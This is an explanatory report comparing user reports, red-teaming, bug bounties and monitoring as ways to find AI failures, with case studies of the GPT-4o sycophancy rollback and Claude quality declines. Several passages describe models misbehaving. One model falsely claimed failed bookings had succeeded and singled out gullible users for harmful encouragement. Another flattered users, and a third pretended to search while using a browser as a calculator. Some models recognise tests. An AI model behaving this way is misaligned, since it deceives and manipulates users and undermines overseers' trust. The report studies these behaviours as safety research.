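# User reports as a safety signal for AI systems, and how they work with red-teaming

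## What user reports and red-teaming are

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots try to find faulty or dangerous behaviour before release, and they keep finding it for as long as people use the product. The best-known way to look for it before release is red-teaming, in which staff, hired outsiders or programs deliberately try to make the system fail so that the developer can fix the problem. A user report is a deliberate statement, by someone who used the system or was affected by it, that it did something wrong. Developers also learn of failures in several other ways, which people often confuse with red-teaming or user reports.

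### The methods compared

According to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, most red-teaming of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) follows four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the findings to correct the system and test later ones. To draw out this behaviour, a tester usually types a request, reads the answer and adapts the next request to it.

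In internal red-teaming, the developer's employees test the system. External red-teaming brings in outsiders, as OpenAI has done since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains why: outsiders know things about medicine, law or regional politics that staff do not, and they have less of a stake in a good result. In one campaign, testers found that GPT-4o, when speaking, sometimes began to imitate the user's voice. In automated red-teaming, programs, often language models, write the attacks, and a second program may grade the answers.

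What testers can find depends on which version of the model they get. A version without safety training shows the model's raw abilities, but customers will never use that version. Testing the released product avoids this problem, but by then customers are already using it.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a fault of a kind the developer has listed. Implicit feedback is user behaviour that a developer takes as a sign of trouble, such as rephrasing, anger or leaving, even though the user reports nothing. In monitoring, the developer's software scans conversations to catch forbidden content or to learn what people use the system for.

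| Method | Who looks | When | With what access | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | The developer's staff | From early development onwards | Unfinished models and early test results | Likely problem areas, first signs of new risks |
| External red-teaming | Invited experts, academic groups, specialist firms | Mostly before release | Whichever version the developer grants | Risks that take outside knowledge to see, ways round safeguards |
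| Automated red-teaming | Programs, often language models | At any time, repeatedly | Usually a direct programming interface | Many variations on failures that a grader can recognise |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | Mostly after release | The public product | Faults on the developer's list |
| User report | Users and other people affected | After release, in ordinary use | The public product and knowledge of their own situation | Whatever struck them as wrong |
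| Implicit feedback | The developer's analysts or software | After release | Records of behaviour | Frustration, giving up |
| Monitoring | The developer's software, sometimes with human reviewers | After release, continuously | Conversations on the service | Rule-breaking content, broad patterns of use |

### One wrong dose

In an invented example, a parent spends an evening asking a chatbot about a feverish toddler and mentions early on that the child weighs 26 pounds. The chatbot converts this to just under 12 kilograms and works out the right dose of a liquid painkiller. Forty messages later, after talk of rashes, thermometers and sleep, the parent asks how much to give next. The chatbot now treats the 26 as kilograms and, in the same calm tone as before, gives a dose about 2.2 times the correct one.

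The developer's staff could catch this before release if somebody thought to test doses late in a long conversation instead of in a single question. Whether anyone does depends largely on the developer's priorities. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour when testing GPT-4. OpenAI's longer list of areas to test includes medicine, with questions about overconfidence and invented citations, but a tester could work through those for days without seeing the model use the wrong weight for a child at message forty.

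A paediatrician on an external team would have a better chance, since she would immediately recognise that the dose was wrong. But she would still need to hold a long, rambling, friendly conversation, and someone whose job is to attack a system has little reason to do that. A program can run thousands of long conversations overnight, but the answers are hard to grade. A classifier that looks for forbidden content will pass a polite answer that gives a worried parent the wrong dose. Only a grader that recalculates the dose from the child's weight will fail it, and building that grader requires someone to have already suspected the arithmetic.

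Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan, and that AI developers have narrowed it to finding flaws in finished models. They think a red team should ask, while the product is still being designed, how people might come to rely on it too much. A team that asked this about anxious parents might have made the chatbot restate the child's weight before every dose. Majumdar and colleagues also accept that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem.

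Someone who found the wrong dose after release would have trouble getting paid for reporting it. OpenAI excludes the content of model responses from its security bounty on the grounds that such safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and directs people to a separate form. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty, for safety. It mainly covers AI agents that attackers hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around account controls. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. The wrong dose might qualify if the finder could describe a discrete remedy for the model's errors with units.

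Unlike all these people, the parent has the medicine bottle, and can report the answer if the label gives a smaller dose. In ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI help page, the parent would tap the thumbs-down under the message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form, *Report Content*, for "potential policy violations or illegal content", but a parent could reasonably conclude that an arithmetic error is neither. A parent who trusts the answer leaves no sign of a problem, while one who doubts it but doesn't report it may still type "are you sure?" or close the window in annoyance. Both reactions are implicit feedback, though an analyst would struggle to tell whether a parent closed the window out of annoyance or because the child had woken up.

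Monitoring would probably miss the error too. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that look for content that may be harmful or may break the company's usage policies, and a question about a child's fever doesn't appear to do either. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has a different tool, Clio, that sorts a batch of conversations into clusters and has Claude label them. Staff might learn from it that many parents ask about doses at night, but they would not learn that one of the answers was wrong.

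### Flaws and incidents, reports and ratings

The chatbot's tendency to lose track of units is a flaw, meaning a property of a system that can cause harm or break its stated rules, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or nearly did, such as the child swallowing the overdose or the parent noticing the mistake after filling the syringe. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, defines an incident slightly differently, as an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Its definition of a flaw includes breaches of implicit as well as explicit policies, so the wrong dose counts even if the developer never wrote a rule about medicines for children. A developer who accepted only reports of harm would not hear about the problem with units until a child had been poisoned.

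Reports also differ from ratings, though people mix them up. A rating, such as a thumbs-down, records that someone disliked an answer, but not whether the reason was a dangerous dose or a tiresome tone. A report contains a claim about what went wrong, which someone else can check. On some products both begin with the same button. In ChatGPT, a user who stops after the first tap has left a rating, and going on to choose a safety concern starts a report.

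A rating without a comment can still provide a lot of evidence. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of Claude presses either thumb, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may study it or train models on it. It removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback. In the case of the dose, an analyst would therefore have all forty messages, including the mistake, but nothing showing where the mistake was and probably no way to ask the parent what was written on the bottle.

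### Where the two practices come from

Red-teaming gets its name from war games. According to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's history, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red for the enemy's. American planners used the same colours for the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. The practice spread quickly in AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, organisers at the hacker conference DEF CON ran the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In October 2023, a US executive order, since repealed, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers.

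The practice of collecting user reports comes from medicine and aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes adverse-event reporting as a proactive system for collecting information about events, both from people who are required to report them and from people who choose to. Whoever sets up such a system has to decide which events count, what a report should contain, who files it and who receives it. In the United States, aviation has the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and two health agencies jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which gathers reports of possible side effects. A patient who reports a fever after a vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

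Website users had meanwhile begun to investigate software without any such system. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named this practice, in which people detect, interpret and probe a program's harmful behaviour while using it. The paper divides the process into four phases: somebody notices a problem, others hear about it, a group forms and tests hypotheses, and ideally someone fixes the problem. In one of its cases, Twitter users posted many images to check whether the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. By the third phase these users were doing something close to red-teaming, which suggests that the two practices differ more in how people start than in what they end up doing.

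Thirty-four authors from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) that developers should open themselves to this kind of outside scrutiny. They asked for standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers. They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue, ban or otherwise punish people who test in good faith and report what they find. Because the same flaw often works against several companies' systems, they called for shared infrastructure to pass reports on. Most of this serves people who set out to look for flaws, rather than users like the parent with the medicine bottle, who was not looking for any.

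### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, start from people like that parent. They propose a mechanism tied to one particular system, open to everybody whom the system affects, and run by an administrator, who may be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body such as a regulator. It has three parts:

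1. Individual reporting: affected people describe specific experiences with the system.
2. Aggregation: the administrator collects and interprets the reports over time, in order to describe in detail how the system behaves.
3. Action that depends on the result: there are findings on which, if the reports bear them out, the administrator will act.

A single report about the dose might look like one parent's confusion. Thirty reports in a month, all from long conversations in which the user gave a weight in pounds, point to a flaw and give an engineer enough detail to start work. Dai and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hospital system collects clinicians' notes on the mistakes of an AI tool that writes up appointments. A pattern in the notes, such as errors with medicines that patients take on a schedule, leads to feedback for the vendor and guidance for the clinicians.

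Dai and colleagues think bug bounties don't meet the definition because a bounty team typically resolves each submission separately and closes it, which satisfies only the first condition. Red-teaming doesn't meet it either, because it often happens before release and draws on groups chosen in advance, while the mechanism has to be open to everyone affected. The objection to bounties is more about how they are usually run than how they are structured, since a developer could also sort submissions by pattern. Dai and colleagues know of at least one bounty for bias that did something similar, and they expect a good mechanism to use many of the same processes as flaw disclosure.

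Entries in incident databases are typically news stories, and they may concern any AI system. The best-known database, the AI Incident Database, had more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it. The paper defines incidents as "harm events to individuals and society". Dai and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using facial-recognition software despite a ban, where the complaint is about the police's use of the software, not a particular malfunction. Adding up such entries gives a rough count of news events by type and severity. It doesn't show how one chatbot handles weights in pounds, and the overdose would probably appear in the database only if a journalist had written about it.

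They know of no public mechanism in mainstream use for AI systems that meets all three conditions. They limit the claim to public or non-proprietary mechanisms, so a developer may already be doing all of this privately with its own reports.

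## What users can find that red-teaming misses, and the reverse

A popular chatbot can hold more conversations in a few seconds than its developer tested in the months before release. This is the simplest reason to expect users to find failures that a red team missed.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of all conversations, and a tester draws n conversations at random from ordinary use. Each one has probability 1 − p of not containing the failure, so the probability that none of them contains it is (1 − p)^n.

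The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when n tests find no failures. The tester sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who runs 10,000 random tests and sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, but can't claim a lower rate with the same confidence.

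The figures in the next table are illustrative. They assume a chatbot with 1.2 billion conversations a week, a developer who ran 10,000 random tests, and users who report one in every thousand failures.

| The failure occurs once in | Chance that it appears in 10,000 tests | Failures per week | Reports per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 conversations | 63% | 120,000 | 120 |
| 100,000 conversations | 10% | 12,000 | 12 |
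| 1 million conversations | 1% | 1,200 | about 1 |
| 10 million conversations | 0.1% | 120 | about 1 every 8 weeks |

The developer would need about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million failure at least once. Users encounter it 1,200 times a week and report it roughly once.

The last column depends on the reporting rate, which is a guess here. The expected number of reports is the number of conversations times p times the reporting rate. If nobody recognises a failure or nobody wants to mention it, the reporting rate is zero and the developer gets no reports, however often it happens.

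The problem grows when AI agents act on their own for long periods. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), more than a billion people might one day run agents continuously, in which case a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

### Searching instead of sampling

Red teams choose which conversations to test instead of drawing them at random, so the formula understates what they can do. A tester who suspects that a chatbot loses track of units will go straight to long conversations in which someone gives a weight in pounds. If the failure happens in one of every thousand such conversations, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. A team that asks about doses only in single questions could run a billion tests and find nothing, because the failure happens only in long conversations.

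Programs that search for failures have a similar weakness. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a program optimising its prompts can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss common behaviour if it searches the wrong kind of prompt or stops at a mediocre one.

A tester may try the right request and still miss a harmful answer by trying it too few times. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without any tricks to get around the safeguards. An automated judge found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at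 least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

Wording mattered too. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times in ordinary language. For one question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A red team that tried the original wording would almost certainly have recorded a refusal. Users try other wordings without meaning to, because each person asks in their own way.

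The model may also notice that somebody is testing it and behave differently. A user with an ordinary problem gives it few clues that would suggest a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every traditional test set, and about 5% of real conversations. This shows that the model can tell the two apart when asked, but it doesn't show that the model behaves better when tested.

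### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

If developers could estimate how often rare failures happen from a few hundred tests, users' advantage in numbers would matter less. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to do this. They start from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model shows a particular behaviour in response. A query that nearly always gets a refusal may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, which is more informative than the refusal itself.

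The riskiest query in a set of 1,000 will usually be riskier than the riskiest in a set of 100, and Jones and colleagues found that this growth tends to follow a regular pattern. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^−4 probability of producing the behaviour being tested for, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−3 probability. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for 100,000. The developer should then expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about once in every 50 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 for the riskiest of 1,000.

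The quantity −log(−log p), where p is now the elicitation probability of the riskiest query, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test set and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples of the queries to predict the riskiest query in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is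 the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, underestimated it 72% of the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to tell whether to expect a failure once a year or every day. The method has larger limitations. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute, and only a smaller one checked for useful instructions in general. Someone also has to name the behaviour beforehand, and the method assumes that future users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses.

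Later methods need less computation to make these estimates. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each bad answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for an altered model by repeatedly shifting computation towards half-written answers that look likely to go wrong. Such estimates remain unreliable for the rarest failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods can return zero for a failure that does happen, or a figure that is consistently too high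 or too low.

Williams and colleagues tested a new model in conditions closer to real use. They took conversations that people had held with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. One program searched the answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and others counted instances of 20 known kinds. A sample like this could include the parent's forty messages about the feverish toddler without a tester having to invent them.

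Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. But the replays' forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. For one behaviour, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate measured later was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay and the live service.

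The replays are also too small to reliably catch the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a replay of one million. When they checked about 700,000 answers from the live service after the release of GPT-5.4, they could count on catching a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least 29 times in a million. Even that threshold assumes that the auditing program recognises any failure that appears ten times in the sample. In the illustrative service above, a failure just below the threshold would happen in about 34,000 conversations a week.

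### What users know

Some failures are rare across all conversations but common for a particular group of users. A chatbot might mistranslate a particular legal term every time, and a court interpreter would see the mistake on her first day. The error would rarely appear in a random sample of all conversations, because few people work as court interpreters in that language. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing processes cover only English, and that most red teamers who are employees have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history and law.

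Dai and colleagues, following earlier research on how people investigate algorithms, write that users draw on lived experience, such as a cultural background, and on knowledge of the setting in which they use the system. Neither requires technical skill. An interpreter who sees a chatbot get a term wrong can report the correct one without knowing what caused the error.

Long use also reveals things that a single test does not. A person who asks for the same weekly summary for six months will notice when an updated model starts dropping the last paragraph. The new model writes only one answer per conversation in the replays, so they can't show how user and model adapt to each other over time. This limitation may matter less than it seems, since Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments.

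Users also connect AI systems to calendars, payment systems and old company databases in combinations that no developer tried. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator for customer-service agents that could run 100 practice conversations in under ten minutes and caught several faults before customers encountered them. The simulator used stand-ins for any tool that would change something in the real world, so it did not test delays, stored data or side effects in the company's own systems. An agent might issue a refund correctly in every simulation, but a slow live payment system might then pay it twice, and the customer would discover the error on a bank statement.

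Testers can't easily fix this by connecting an unreleased model to live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to predict. Simulations are improving, however. Williams and colleagues gave a simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a record of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model that compared real and simulated coding sessions could barely tell them apart. The sessions came from OpenAI's own staff, and the researchers used only those for which they had the full state of the code. They would rarely have that for a customer's private systems.

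Users have evidence from outside the conversation, such as a bank statement or the label on a medicine bottle. They may also learn days later that the recommended part didn't fit or that the court rejected the form. A grader that reads only the transcript can't detect these failures, and the developer won't learn of them unless the user reports them.

People already share some of this knowledge on social media, but Dai and colleagues point out that posts spread when they are funny or alarming, or when a failure affects almost everyone. If a chatbot gives bad advice about one benefit for disabled veterans, few people will notice, and their posts are unlikely to spread. A reporting channel could still bring the problem to light if every report is read.

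### The distance between red teams and users

Red teams could learn some of these things by talking to users. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming for generative AI or worked closely with those who did, and found that they rarely had contact with users. When asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they gave vague answers. One tester named people who easily believe others, another named teenagers, and a third named only the customers of her company's shopping platform.

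Several testers tried to imagine what a user would do, while others worked from lists. At a social media company, four people divided up a set of keywords and watched for them in AI-written comments. A specialist testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat the terms.

Bringing in experts didn't always help teams predict how users would react. One team building a therapy chatbot invited psychologists to help train it, and they recommended standard questionnaires. An engineer on the team said the questionnaires were sound, but that users often felt confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them, and that long ones could make some users anxious. The psychologists knew how patients respond to a therapist, but users responded differently to a chatbot.

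Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes happened just before public release. Serious findings were expensive to act on by then, and managers didn't always welcome them. In one project, testers of a weather-prediction product found that they could break in and pause its sensors. Their managers were furious and ordered them to stop. At another company, the testers were so familiar with how their colleagues had trained the model that they tended to look for faults where those colleagues had already added defences.

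These interviews can't show how common such problems are, because the researchers found many participants through personal contacts, more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience, and five were university researchers. The interviews are also weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have more money and staff for testing. One team in the study did stay close to its users. When people testing the therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, the company arranged for a counsellor to follow up. Ren and colleagues recommend that red teams start earlier and do research with users, including people who are likely to misuse the product.

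### What users miss or keep to themselves

A user who wants a harmful answer won't report getting one. One request in Angell and colleagues' tests is for instructions on writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details, and someone who gets a useful answer has no reason to complain. People sometimes provoke a dangerous answer out of curiosity and post it online, but a developer who relied on reports would almost never hear from criminals. To find misuse, the developer needs red-teaming before release and monitoring afterwards.

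Dangerous capabilities are even harder to find through user reports. Very few people ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and most of them couldn't tell whether the answer would work. A chemist on a red team can judge this before release, under controlled conditions and with access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A user could report the answer only after someone had received the instructions, and some harms are so severe that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

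Users may also fail to report an answer because they like it. A chatbot that praises a weak business plan gives bad advice, but the person who wrote the plan may be delighted. The measurements for GPT-5.4 suggest how such a problem could grow unnoticed. Emotional reliance, one of the kinds of forbidden content that Williams and colleagues tracked, rose from about 13 cases per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 32 with GPT-5.4, although the replays had predicted a slight fall. Automated graders produced these figures, which don't show whether anyone complained. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot's company seems unlikely to report the problem. But users do sometimes object when flattery becomes too obvious, and their complaints helped push OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

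Other errors are invisible to users. In one example, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking and badly underestimated, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. A user who saw a correct sum would have little reason to suspect this. The graders looking for this kind of deception could read the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to the public. Many ordinary mistakes are just as hard to spot, because people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. For example, a parent without the medicine bottle would have had nothing to check the wrong dose against.

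Finally, some of the people an AI system harms never use it. Someone who receives a fraudulent email doesn't know that a chatbot wrote it and has no conversation to report. Someone whose bank turns down a loan on an algorithm's advice sees only one refusal, which may look reasonable. Dai and colleagues imagine a non-profit organisation that collects reports from many applicants and finds that the bank rejects financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, which no applicant could have seen alone. To take part, applicants would first have to learn that an algorithm was involved, and they would need a way to report from outside the product.

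## Cases in which outsiders noticed what tests had passed

Between April 2025 and July 2026, people outside OpenAI and Anthropic helped expose four failures that the companies' own tests or staff had missed or misjudged. Users of ChatGPT and Claude complained about three of them. The fourth came to light at Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's models had attacked.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

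On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) later explained why the company had thought the update was ready. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product.

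Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before release said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) for some time, but it hadn't told these testers to look for it, and none of its release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, and a change of personality didn't obviously count as either. The company had to weigh a few testers' unease against good test results, and it decided to release the model.

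The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. According to Dai and colleagues, people complained online that the new version was annoying and did worse even on quantitative tasks. More alarmingly, it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and agreed that the earth was flat. Some people gave it absurd or dangerous prompts to see how far it would go, which Dai and colleagues compare to informal red-teaming.

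By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to users. OpenAI lists user feedback among several signals it watched over the weekend, while Dai and colleagues write that the company noticed because enough people posted about the same problem. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Staff might have noticed the problem from usage data alone, though the A/B test data had already misled them once.

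OpenAI then changed its release process and promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase in which volunteers would comment on some updates before release, and said it would publish known limitations even for small updates.

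### Feedback as evidence and feedback as reward

Users probably helped get the update withdrawn by complaining about a problem that users' ratings had probably helped cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of simultaneous changes to memory and training data.

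Adding a new signal to training can change which answers it favours. Suppose training scores each answer by R = (1 − w)q + wu, where q is a measure of quality, u is the average user rating and w is the weight on ratings. As an invented example, give an honest answer q = 0.9 and u = 0.6, and a flattering one q = 0.7 and u = 0.9. With w at 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.81 and the flattering one 0.76, but with w at 0.5, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80. Users' ratings are the same in both cases, but once w passes 0.4, training pushes the model towards flattery.

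When a developer uses feedback as evidence, someone works out what a rating or comment shows about an answer and then decides what to change. If the developer instead uses it as reward, training moves the model towards whatever gets better ratings, and nobody has to ask why. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that has just praised their weak business plan. An analyst who reads the conversation can see that the praise was undeserved, but training on the thumbs-up alone will make such praise more likely.

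A developer can treat feedback as evidence and still misread it. OpenAI did this with the A/B test ratings when it took the fact that people liked the model as a sign that it was ready.

Researchers had seen worse results in simulation five months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They had it talk to users simulated by language models and collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for its answers. They trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and repeated the process.

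Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harmful things that earned good ratings. In one setting, it tried to book a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, it acted as a therapy chatbot and learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone.

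The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users give sensible feedback and left only 2% who rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify the 2% and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers had made these users' background notes suggest that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which helped the model identify them, and real users may be harder to tell apart.

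Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer would have seen acceptable results alongside rising user satisfaction.

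The users in this experiment were simulated, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o used ratings as one signal among many and produced a milder fault, flattery of users in general. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI kept training on feedback but said it would revise its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

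### Two declines in the quality of Claude

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods in which users complained that Claude had got worse. Claude made mistakes in code, inserted stray characters or forgot what it was doing, but neither account describes a dangerous answer. They are relevant to safety only by analogy, as examples of how long a fault can last when tests miss it.

The earlier decline began on August 5, 2025, when an error started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to report worse answers early that month, but their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

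A hypothetical example illustrates a possible reason. Suppose people complain about one in 100 ordinary answers and one in ten degraded ones. If 0.8% of answers are degraded, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.07%, which would be easy to miss in a busy week. If 16% are degraded, the complaint rate rises to 2.4%.

The error reached 16 per cent in its worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change on August 29 sent more traffic to the wrong servers. By then Anthropic had introduced two more bugs, on August 25 and 26, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them with such an ordinary-looking change.

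The complaints also contradicted each other. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people got repeated poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and released fixes between September 2 and 18. User reports helped show how far one of the bugs had spread. Engineers had observed it in the model Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. They later noticed complaints about another model, Opus 3, that were consistent with the same bug, and rolled back the change for it on September 12.

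Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final answer may show little sign of the problem. The company's privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read conversations, slowed the investigation further. Afterwards Anthropic built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service and develop better tools for investigating users' feedback.

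Seven months later Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about another decline with three causes. One cause began with complaints from Claude Code users, who had found in February 2026 that the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium, because its tests showed only a slight loss of intelligence and much shorter waits. Users soon said that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people didn't change it, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default.

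On March 26, Anthropic made a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the software keep clearing it on every later turn. Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users complained of repetition and odd choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce internally, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10.

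On April 16 the company instructed Claude Code to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but engineers ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. They removed the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different people at different times, so together the complaints seemed to describe a vague general decline. Anthropic had started looking into the complaints in early March, but at first its staff could not reproduce the faults in their own use or in evaluations.

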